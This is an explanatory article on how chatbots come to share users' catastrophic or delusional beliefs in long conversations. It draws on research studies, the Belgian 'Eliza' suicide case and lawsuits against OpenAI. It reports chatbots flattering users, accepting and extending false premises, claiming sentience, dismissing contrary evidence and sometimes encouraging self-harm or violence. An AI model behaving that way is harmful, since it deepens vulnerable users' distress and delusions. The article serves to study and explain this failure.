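# How language models come to share a user's catastrophic worldview in long conversations

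## How a long chatbot conversation works

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its replies with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In some long conversations about a user's fears, the chatbot stops questioning the user's belief that the world is ending, that the climate is beyond saving or that a hidden power is at work, and starts writing replies that assume it is true. A few users have died by suicide after such conversations.

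The following example is invented. A woman asks a chatbot whether the world can still keep warming below 1.5 degrees. It replies that the world probably can't, but that 1.7 degrees would do far less damage than 2.5, so what governments do in the next decade still matters a lot. She writes that she hasn't slept properly since the summer's fires, and the chatbot responds with sympathy. An hour later she writes that "every tenth of a degree" is something people tell children, and the chatbot concedes that much official optimism is hollow. By the sixtieth message it has begun to say "we", writing that we are past the point where policy could matter and that few people are brave enough to see it. Near the two-hundredth message she asks whether she should still go back to college in the autumn. The chatbot considers the question carefully, but it assumes there will be no society left in which to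 use the degree.

Over the conversation, "It is too late" went from a fear the chatbot could check against the evidence to a claim both sides treated as fact and reasoned from. This is premise acceptance, which means treating the user's factual claim about the world as true and reasoning from it. It differs from emotional validation, which means acknowledging that a person's feeling is real and understandable. The chatbot could have validated her feelings all night without accepting any claim about the atmosphere. A model that agreed with her in its first reply would show sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, but not the gradual change described here. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) examines whether each model tested treats the earlier dialogue as "a worldview to inherit or as evidence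 to evaluate".

### What the model reads before it replies

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far, called its context, to compute how likely each possible next token is. It then picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A mechanism called attention weighs how relevant each earlier part of the context is to the next token.

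The model itself doesn't change between replies. When a user sends her two-hundredth message, the software gives the model the whole conversation again, with the new message at the end, and the model continues the text. The chatbot's earlier concessions are part of that text like everything else, and nothing marks which of them had any basis.

In an experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, a researcher posed as "Lee", a fictional user with depression and dissociation who had withdrawn from other people. "Lee" talked with OpenAI's GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns, until the two had developed an elaborate theory that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave the transcript to five other models. Each treated the chatbot's half as its own earlier output, because a model receives inserted history in exactly the same form as history it has produced.

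A model can draw on only as much of a conversation as fits in its context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. The first ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Lee's conversation ran to roughly 30,000 tokens, so that early system would have taken in only about the last sixteen turns. The five models that received the transcript had windows of 128,000 to two million tokens.

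Several chatbots now also have a memory that keeps details from one conversation and supplies them in later ones, so a user can pursue one theme with the same apparent companion across weeks of separate chats. Nicholls and colleagues argue that delusions involving chatbots could not have taken their present form without this growth in context. That seems right for conversations of thousands of messages, but context windows were still small when the Belgian man died by suicide, by early 2023, after weeks of talking with a chatbot about the climate.

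After its first stage of training, a language model continues any text in the same vein, and the most likely continuation of a despairing forum thread is more despair. Companies therefore train the model further, on examples of good replies and judgements of which replies are better, until it reliably writes as a helpful assistant. This stage is called post-training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work in which more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies and advised on the approach. In one of its example conversations, a user believes, after many earlier messages, that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The desired reply takes the fear seriously and states plainly that no aircraft can do that.

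Post-training gives a chatbot its assistant character, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also trace chatbots' people-pleasing to it. Post-training ends before the conversation begins, while the context keeps growing, so the model can move away from its trained character as the conversation goes on. This is called persona drift.

### The app and the developer interface

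Most people use these models in an app or on a website. Most researchers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software exchange text with the model, because they can run large experiments cheaply that way. The same model can behave differently in an app, where the company adds a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) and may add moderation filters, memory and crisis-line banners. OpenAI's app also reminds users to take breaks in long sessions and moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model, so a user may not be talking to the model they chose.

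Kirgis and colleagues measured the difference between the app and the API using fourteen opening messages about conspiracies, mania, psychosis and pseudo-science. They ran each message with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each (they call an exchange a turn; by the count used here, each conversation had 40 turns). Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as in the app, on a measure that combined flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. In the app, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the gap was much smaller and ran in the opposite direction, with the app version somewhat worse. Researchers therefore can't estimate behaviour in the app by adjusting API results by a fixed factor. API results are not stable over time either, as one API model's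 behaviour had reversed when the team tested it again two months later.

The nonprofit Transluce studied the same problem in August 2026 with privileged access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that, apart from crisis-line banners, models are not generally safer in the consumer app than through the API. This is consistent with the GPT-5 result but harder to reconcile with the GPT-4o result. However, Transluce could test the older generation only through the API, because the companies had already withdrawn those models from their apps. Most of the evidence on how the app and API compare for GPT-4o, which figures in documented cases of delusion, therefore comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who ran fourteen conversations per condition. They also used the app's temporary-chat mode to stop one conversation from affecting the next, so their experiment did not reproduce the situation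 of a person whose chatbot has months of saved details.

### Simulated users and LLM judges

Researchers cannot send people in crisis to a chatbot, so they test models with simulated users, which are other models instructed to play a person with set traits. An LLM judge, also a language model, then scores the replies against a rubric. *AI induced psychosis*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, tested eleven models this way for about $100. xAI's Grok-4 played nine characters who grow more psychotic over 12 turns, and it also graded the models' replies.

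Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about twenty messages each, using 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the AI companies scanned a week of real chats and passed on anonymized patterns to make the simulated users more realistic.

How well a model judge can be checked depends partly on how reliable the human graders are. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants and GPT-5 grade the same replies for eight behaviours. The research assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a moderate correlation of 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. This is better evidence that GPT-5 is consistent than that it is accurate, since a consistent grader will correlate better with two noisy ones than they do with each other.

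For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 real messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a Gemini model to label them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the researchers' own with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The researchers agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.61.

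Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a language model can authentically play a person in crisis, and they point out that most simulated conversations run for 8 to 20 turns, while reported cases often run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges. They also cite studies in which LLM judges overrated replies and missed failures that human experts caught. LLM judges can err towards alarm too. Anthropic has Claude read samples of real conversations and answer fixed questions about each. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company warns outside researchers that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, with no option to answer "nothing notable", it will find one every time, and the totals will overstate the harm.

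### What to call it

The press calls the severe cases "AI psychosis", and the name was still in use in October 2026. That month, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) described a study of such cases at one large medical center, where 61 percent involved patients in a first episode of psychosis.

Many researchers avoid the term "AI psychosis". In medicine, psychosis is a broad clinical picture in which delusions occur alongside hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, and trouble functioning. Nicholls and colleagues observe that the reported chatbot cases mostly consist of delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, and typically lack the rest. They prefer "AI-associated delusions", which doesn't assume a diagnosis and leaves open whether the chatbot caused the belief, worsened it or was merely present. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions" for a similar reason,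 since a delusion is a symptom that many conditions can produce. The hospital figures don't really contradict the observation that most reported cases are delusions alone, because hospitals see the people who are ill enough to come in.

Neither name fits the woman in the invented conversation. A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Her belief began close to the scientific evidence, and at the tenth message a better reply might have changed her mind. She was catastrophizing, which means moving from a worry to the worst possible outcome and treating that outcome as likely or certain. The delusions in reported cases mostly involve messianic revelations, the conviction that the AI is conscious, or romantic attachment to it, and research has largely focused on those subjects. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so their data would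 not have included a conversation like hers. The experiments described above simulate delusion, mania, conspiracy belief or suicidal crisis, and none of them tested whether their results apply to ordinary despair about the climate.

### How many users are affected

The most widely cited numbers come from OpenAI's October 2025 announcement and still appear to be the newest of their kind. The company estimated the shares of weekly users and of messages that showed each of three kinds of sign.

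| What OpenAI counted | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users: explicit indicators only; messages: explicit or implicit, including suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the first two user shares as numbers of people: 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. ChatGPT has grown since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new percentages, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion in September. At one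 billion users, the same shares would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people a week, but OpenAI warned that the shares might change materially as its methods and users changed.

Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which is also the share of messages it flagged for psychosis or mania. Among a million people, a test that caught every true case and wrongly flagged one healthy person in a thousand would flag the 100 who are ill and about 1,000 who are not. OpenAI acknowledges that its system tolerates some false positives, but it published no error rate with the estimates. The three groups also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

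Even a perfect count would not show how many people a chatbot had harmed, because people with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts also use ChatGPT, and the percentages include those who already had symptoms when they started using it. Nicholls and colleagues make this point about both OpenAI's estimate and a study of Claude that found severe "reality distortion potential" at a comparable rate. The companies use different definitions and detection methods, and delusional beliefs are not especially rare in the general population.

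Figures on long sessions are even scarcer. OpenAI says that fewer than 2 percent of teenage users chat for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames much of the ignorance on the companies' deliberate secrecy. Researchers who studied how often mental health comes up in public chatbot conversations have called for standardized reporting, according to epocrates' summary of their paper (2026).

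None of OpenAI's three categories covers hopelessness about the world. The woman who gave up on college showed no sign of psychosis or mania and expressed no suicidal intent. Unless OpenAI's system had detected an unusual attachment to the chatbot, her two hundred messages would have counted as ordinary use.

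## The reported cases and what their transcripts show

*Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call 1813 in Belgium.*

Journalists and families have linked several deaths to long conversations with chatbots. One of the earliest cases began with despair about the climate, and a newspaper read the conversations.

### A Belgian father and a chatbot called Eliza

In March 2023 a Belgian widow told the newspaper La Libre about her husband, a health researcher in his thirties who had recently died by suicide. The couple, whom the paper called Pierre and Claire to protect the family, had two young children. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) is the main source on the case, and other outlets drew on it.

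Claire said the trouble began about two years earlier. Pierre had started a doctorate, lost heart after a disappointing publication and set the thesis aside. He began reading about climate change and couldn't stop. He had eco-anxiety, or persistent distress about climate change and environmental loss. This is not in itself a disorder, but his was severe enough that he withdrew from his family. Claire said he no longer saw any human solution to global warming and put his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious.

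Six weeks before his death, he began talking to Eliza, a chatbot from an American start-up. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives the app's name as Chai. La Libre mistakenly wrote that Eliza used ChatGPT's technology. The Brussels Times explained, when it corrected the same error, that the model was GPT-J, an open-source system from EleutherAI, so the case is not evidence about ChatGPT.

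La Libre's journalists read the conversations, which the family had found on Pierre's computer and phone. The conversations began with a rational discussion of overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and technologies that might help. Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. Later, when he worried about what would become of his wife and children, it wrote that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that it would stay with him forever. He also told it about his suicidal thoughts, and Belga News Agency reported that Eliza did not try to dissuade him.

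The chatbot showed premise acceptance when it went along with Pierre's reasoning about the climate. Its message about his family went further, because Pierre had only asked a worried question and the chatbot replied by asserting a catastrophe.

The best-known detail of the case comes from Claire, who had read the conversations. She said the relationship turned mystical and Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza agreed to take care of the planet and save humanity through AI. La Libre printed her description but not the messages, and it didn't report Eliza's answer, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot accepted the bargain, encouraged it or let it pass.

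The bargain made sense only to someone who believed that an AI could rescue the climate. La Libre concluded that Pierre had acquired this belief through Eliza. Claire's account seems to place it earlier, when he was withdrawing into his reading. If she has the order right, he already believed this when he started talking to Eliza, an AI that would reply to him.

Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agrees. Their opinion carries some weight because they knew him, but neither can know what he would have done otherwise. He had been through a crisis a year before his death, well before he found Eliza. Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty decided that he needed neither admission nor treatment.

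The chatbot's founder told La Libre that his team was "working to improve the safety of the AI". The app began showing a message that directed users who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services. Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, called the death "a grave precedent" and said the first task was to establish who was responsible for such events.

### Prophecy and conspiracy

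Much of the public evidence about the later ChatGPT cases comes from lawsuits. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and they write the complaint before any court has tested the claims.

Christian Madison, an accountant from Alabama, died in June 2025 at 29. Early reports did not describe her death as a suicide, but lawyers for her estate and her young son say it was one. They sued OpenAI in California in June 2026, and the suit became public in July, according to *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

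The lawyers allege that Madison started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses, and that the model, GPT-4o, gradually convinced her that it was her friend, her love and eventually her God. According to the lawyers' account in AL.com's *ChatGPT convinced an Alabama woman to end her life* (2026), Madison told the chatbot her prophecies, and it compiled them into religious texts and gave interpretations that kept returning to death, pain and sacrifice. If that is accurate, the chatbot gave her own ideas back to her as scripture and added darker themes. The lawyers say it persuaded her that she was a prophet destined to heal humanity, that she had to die to fulfil this destiny and that she would be resurrected.

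Pierre and Madison both allegedly came to see their own deaths as a service to humanity. Claire said the idea was Pierre's, while Madison's lawyers say that in her case it came from the chatbot. Only Madison's full transcript, read in order, could show who first connected her prophecies with her death. OpenAI did not reply to Harrison Dupré's request for comment, and AL.com could not immediately reach the company.

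In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a case involving conspiracy beliefs. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, that August. Lawyers for his estate allege that ChatGPT told him he had correctly uncovered a global plot to create a worldwide crisis by faking an alien invasion, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. They say it also told him that he had computer chips in his brain, that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and that his love had given the program a soul. Later, they say, it told him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

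The lawyers also wrote that this was a delusional world Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". He had divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol. The allegations cannot establish whether he would have reached the same conclusions alone or would have given them up if the chatbot had firmly disagreed.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The Old Greenwich deaths led to two suits. A bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court. About three weeks later, in December 2025, Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit, arguing that it would duplicate the state litigation and waste court resources (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026).

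In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit, so it can proceed alongside the state one. Federal courts may defer to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's suicide.

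The bank's suit is one of many against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 such suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The suits all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs. By December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, as reported in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Neither Harrison Dupré nor AL.com reported whether the Madison suit had joined them.

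OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from product liability law's stricter standards. The families reply that the company made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that these count as defects. That question was still open on December 1. Neither the coordination of the suits nor Seeborg's ruling decided whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

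One of the newest lawsuits describes something closer to plain hopelessness than most do. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and questions about faith before he died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers allege that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced bleak existential ideas that he hadn't asked for. They also allege that it kept the conversation going after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

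Mathias's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the conversations led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count shows how much the theme dominated, but not who kept returning to it. If the allegations are true, the shared belief in this case was a pessimistic view of life that didn't involve a prophecy or plot.

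State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on October 14, after Florida filed its own in June. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They list encouragement of paranoia and delusions among the harms, and they describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent. They can win on the main charge by proving that OpenAI misled the public, without proving what caused any one person's death.

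### A death without a shared worldview

A chatbot can figure in a reported suicide without sharing any belief about the world with the user. Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026). Nobody has reported that she and the chatbot developed a theory, a prophecy or a belief in an enemy together.

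The concern in her case is that she shared her thoughts with the chatbot but kept them secret from the people who might have helped. A chatbot that never accepted a false premise could still leave a user isolated in this way, so training models to question catastrophic beliefs would not by itself have addressed this problem.

### Inside 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues had 4,761 conversations from 19 users, far more material than a lawyer's selection of quotations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067, and one user supplied 31 percent of all the messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

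The team read samples of the logs, drafted 53 codes and narrowed them to 28. Each code describes something a single message might contain, such as a user expressing isolation or a chatbot dismissing evidence against a belief. The Gemini model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how clearly it fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes but required a 9 for codes concerning harm.

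By this method, 15.5 percent of user messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent of its messages. A broader category, which also includes talk of awakening and treating the chatbot as a person, covered more than 45 percent of all messages.

The researchers often saw the chatbot rephrase a user's idea, extend it, and add that the user was unique and the idea momentous. Chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. The total for sycophancy is harder to interpret because it includes messages that merely summarize what the user has said. Those made up 36.3 percent of chatbot messages and may well also appear in harmless conversations.

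One log shows a chatbot defending a belief against the user's own doubts. The user was discussing whether AI is sentient and brought in articles and accounts from acquaintances that counted against the idea. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that powerful people had worked hard to suppress. Checking the belief with other people, as a friend or doctor would advise, didn't help in this conversation.

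The preprint gives conflicting figures for three findings. The researchers' summary of the study, which cites the version published at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, gives only one figure for each.

| Finding | Preprint | Researchers' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages showing sycophancy | More than 80% or more than 70% | More than 70% |
| Users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot | 19 of 19 or 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
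| Cases in which the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence after a user expressed violent thoughts | 17% or 33.3% | 33.3% |

The summary's figures are safer to use. The 17 percent is probably a mistake, since 16.7 percent is the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

### How the chatbots answered suicidal messages

Two of the researchers read every message that the Gemini model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They could not check the other messages by hand, so the 69 exclude any suicidal messages the model missed, perhaps because the user wrote in euphemisms. One person may also have written many of the 69, so the figure is not a count of separate crises.

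After these messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2 percent of cases, a form of emotional validation that the researchers regard as potentially helpful. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent, or about seven cases. These categories overlap because a chatbot can do more than one of these things. More worrying, the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor mentioned any other source of help in over four cases in ten.

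When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases, less than a third of the rate at which they discouraged self-harm. In one log, a user who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide concluded that they had to kill the company's employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. Unlike the counts of suicidal and violent messages, the labels on the chatbot's replies come directly from the Gemini model. It agreed only moderately with the researchers, and most of its errors were finding a code where they did not. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each code, the model found a match in 49, while a majority of the human raters found one in 25. If that held across the whole collection, the true rates would on average be about half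 the reported ones. Accuracy also varied widely between codes. For chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the model's agreement with the researchers was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08).

### What self-selected cases can show

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on an ambitious theory. Madison's lawyers describe the same start. The chatbot's strong approval sometimes led users to treat it as an "intellectual authority". Some interviewees published what they had produced with the chatbot, contacted outsiders or pursued patents, and some lost sleep, money or relationships.

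Many of the people who gave Moore and colleagues their logs also took part in these interviews, so the interviews do not independently confirm the transcripts. Some had also told their stories to the press. The same few people can therefore appear in a news story, a transcript study and an interview study, and a reader who counts each appearance as a new case will overestimate how much evidence there is.

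The sample is also selected by outcome. The researchers looked for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, partly through a support group, and kept only logs with signs of delusion. Such a sample can prove that a behaviour occurs and show what it looks like in detail, but it can't show how common the behaviour is, because people whose chatbot talked them out of a frightening idea had no reason to volunteer. Psychiatric records avoid part of this problem. A review of case notes from a large psychiatric service, cited by Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, but these patients were already in treatment.

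Cause is even harder to establish, because the study has no comparison group of similar people whose conversations ended well. For example, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The affection may have kept users talking, or users who were already attached may have both written such messages and stayed longer. A statistical model built on the same transcripts is meant to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots directly for behaviours linked to delusions.

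The study provides limited evidence about despair over the state of the world, because the researchers' summaries of the 19 logs do not mention the climate or the end of the world. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved AI sentience. Six included rituals, four supernatural powers, and three a feeling of being watched. The main evidence of a chatbot joining a user in despair about the planet is still what La Libre's journalists read in Pierre's conversations. The model he used has little in common with the chatbots people use now.

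## Catastrophizing, rumination, delusion and justified alarm

Pierre's fear began with real findings about the climate, but he became convinced that no human effort could help. Psychologists were studying how people make this kind of shift long before chatbots existed. Almost all their evidence comes from people answering an interviewer, talking with friends or thinking alone, so it can suggest but not establish what a chatbot might do to a worried user.

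### The catastrophizing interview

The psychotherapist Albert Ellis used "catastrophizing" to mean seeing any bad outcome as intolerable, when it would probably be worse in anticipation than in reality. Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, described people who always think of the worst and expect it to happen to them. *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* (Pike, Serfaty and Robinson, 2021) distinguishes these two mistakes. The first exaggerates how bad an outcome would be, and the second how likely it is. Ellis's version fits a fear of social rejection better than a fear of ecological collapse, which really would be terrible. Someone who dreads collapse is more likely to be wrong about its probability, or about whether anything can still limit the damage.

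Vasey and Borkovec (1992), in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*, more or less reversed a therapist's technique for defusing catastrophic thoughts. They compared students who worried for at least half the day with students who worried for a tenth of it or less. Osleger (2012), in *Can the catastrophizing interview technique be used to develop understanding of childhood*, describes the procedure. Each student listed current worries for two minutes and picked the one that had preoccupied them most that week. The interviewer asked what worried them about it, then asked what would be fearful or bad about their answer if it happened. The interviewer repeated this second question for each new answer. The interview ended when the student couldn't think of a new answer, refused to go on or gave the same general answer three times.

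Someone who worries about wildfires, for example, might answer that the fires will come back every summer. Asked why that would be bad, she might say that people will leave the town, and then that the school will close. A few questions later, she might say that nothing she builds there will last. Each step sounds plausible if the previous one has happened. But if each of five steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of all five happening would be only about 17 percent.

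The worriers produced 14.2 steps on average and the non-worriers 9.1. The worriers also rated the events in their chains as more likely to happen, and they grew more uncomfortable as the interview went on, while the non-worriers reported no change in discomfort. The events were mostly the same in both groups. Pike and colleagues write that the worriers' steps were also more catastrophic. Vasey and Borkovec didn't report that, although a later study of only 20 people did find more serious outcomes among high worriers.

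Vasey and Borkovec suspected that worriers had a stock of answers ready from long practice. Later experiments, which Osleger reviews, suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. Davey and Levy asked people to imagine the worries they would have if they were the Statue of Liberty, a topic nobody had rehearsed, and worriers still produced more steps than non-worriers. Mood also matters, since people who watched a negative television news item felt worse and then produced longer chains about their worries.

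A person's reason for stopping seems to matter too. Startup and Davey put people in a good or bad mood and raised or lowered their sense of responsibility for thinking a problem through. Those who felt more responsible produced more steps in a bad mood but fewer in a good mood. One explanation is that people who intend to cover every possibility take a bad mood as a sign that they haven't finished. But the experimenters didn't check what rules people used to decide when to stop, and most of this work involved students or other volunteers without a diagnosis.

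Many chatbots end their replies with a question, and in a conversation about a fear the question is often about the last thing the user wrote. This resembles the catastrophizing interview, though no experiment described here has tested the analogy. The resemblance is fairly close in one respect. Vasey and Borkovec's interviewer asked what would be bad about an event *if it did happen*. In the version that researchers later adopted, the interviewer drops the "if" and asks, "What is it that worries you about X?" A chatbot that asks what frightens a user most about the coming collapse also takes the collapse for granted, if only for the sake of the question.

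The analogy also has limits. A chatbot can supply the next disaster itself, which the interviewer never does. It will normally keep replying for as long as the user keeps writing, whereas the interviewer stops after three repetitions. A chatbot can just as easily ask how likely the next step is, or what the user would do if it came, which is roughly what a therapist would ask.

Pike and colleagues are concerned that the interview pushes people to produce more steps than they would have reached on their own. That is a flaw in a measure, but it is also the reason to take the analogy seriously. Some researchers use the procedure because they expect it to make people worry. In *The interaction of affective with psychotic processes*, an experiment with patients who had persecutory delusions, the experimenter induced worry by leading patients through at least ten steps for each of two non-paranoid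 worries. The patients then closed their eyes and worried for five more minutes.

### Rumination

Catastrophizing is about the future. Rumination is repetitive, passive dwelling on distress and its causes and consequences, and it need not involve any prediction. The two overlap so much that *A Transdiagnostic Approach to Pain and Emotion* treats them, along with worry, as forms of one process, repetitive negative thinking.

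The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema made rumination central to her response styles theory, which holds that how people respond to a low mood affects how bad it becomes. According to the theory, people who keep dwelling on their feelings without doing anything about the problem deepen the mood and raise their risk of depression.

To test this, experimenters had to make people ruminate. *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* describes the standard method, in which participants spend eight minutes on 45 deliberately emotionally neutral prompts about themselves, such as what their feelings might mean or how quickly they are thinking. A comparison group gets a distracting task instead.

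*The Interaction of Mood and Rumination in Depression* (Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2009) reviews experiments comparing rumination with distraction. Rumination consistently left people with many depressive symptoms in a worse mood than distraction did, but had no such effect on people with few symptoms. However, when experimenters first made ordinary volunteers sad or angry, those who ruminated felt worse afterwards than those who were distracted. These experiments can't show whether this carries over to chatbots, but if it does, a chatbot could make a user who is already low feel worse by asking questions that look harmless.

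In their own experiment, Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema showed 83 people, about half of them with many depressive symptoms, either a funny scene from *When Harry Met Sally* or a sad one from *The Champ*. Everyone then ruminated for eight minutes and recalled memories in response to 18 words. To the researchers' surprise, everyone's mood returned to where it had been before the film. The people with more depressive symptoms recalled more negative memories whichever film they had seen, even when the cue was a neutral word such as "bread". A long spell of low mood may therefore affect which memories people recall more than a passing sadness does. Because everyone ruminated, the experiment can't show whether distraction would have left them feeling better.

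*Rethinking Rumination*, a review by Nolen-Hoeksema, Wisco and Lyubomirsky (2008), found good support for the theory that rumination worsens depression, makes thinking more negative, interferes with problem solving and erodes support from other people. It also revised the theory to say that rumination predicts who will become depressed more consistently than it predicts how long a depression will last. The review linked rumination to other problems, including anxiety and self-harm.

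Some ways of thinking about one's own sadness do more damage than others. In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) suspected that some items on the standard rumination questionnaire were so similar to questions about depression that scores on the two were bound to correlate. They removed 12 of the 22 items, and the remaining ten split evenly into two groups, brooding and reflection. Brooding covers thoughts such as "Why do I have problems other people don't have?" Reflection covers deliberate attempts to understand, such as "Write down what you are thinking and analyze it".

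Among 1,130 adults in California, brooding had a correlation of 0.37 with depressive symptoms a year later, while reflection had a correlation of only 0.08. Those figures aren't adjusted for the brooders already being more depressed at the start. According to *How do Rumination and Social Problem Solving Intensify Depression?*, several later studies found the same general pattern, with reflection linked either to less depression later or to no difference.

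Typing out a fear for a chatbot to discuss looks a lot like what the reflection item describes. A user could work out what she is afraid of and what she might do about it, or she could spend two hours on why everyone else gets to have a future. Measuring word count or session length would not distinguish these two uses.

### Co-rumination

In 2002, the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the idea of co-rumination, in which two friends go over problems and bad feelings together, at length and repeatedly. Earlier research had found that confiding in someone brings people closer and that dwelling on bad feelings makes them worse, and Rose suspected that co-rumination could do both. In her survey of 608 children in the third, fifth, seventh and ninth grades, those who co-ruminated more had closer, better friendships but also more signs of depression and anxiety. Girls reported co-ruminating more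 than boys did.

A single survey can't show which came first, so Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller followed 813 children in the same grades for six months. According to Youth Today's summary, *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007), co-rumination among girls predicted later increases in friendship quality and in symptoms of depression and anxiety, and these in turn predicted more co-rumination. Among boys, it predicted better friendships but no increase in symptoms.

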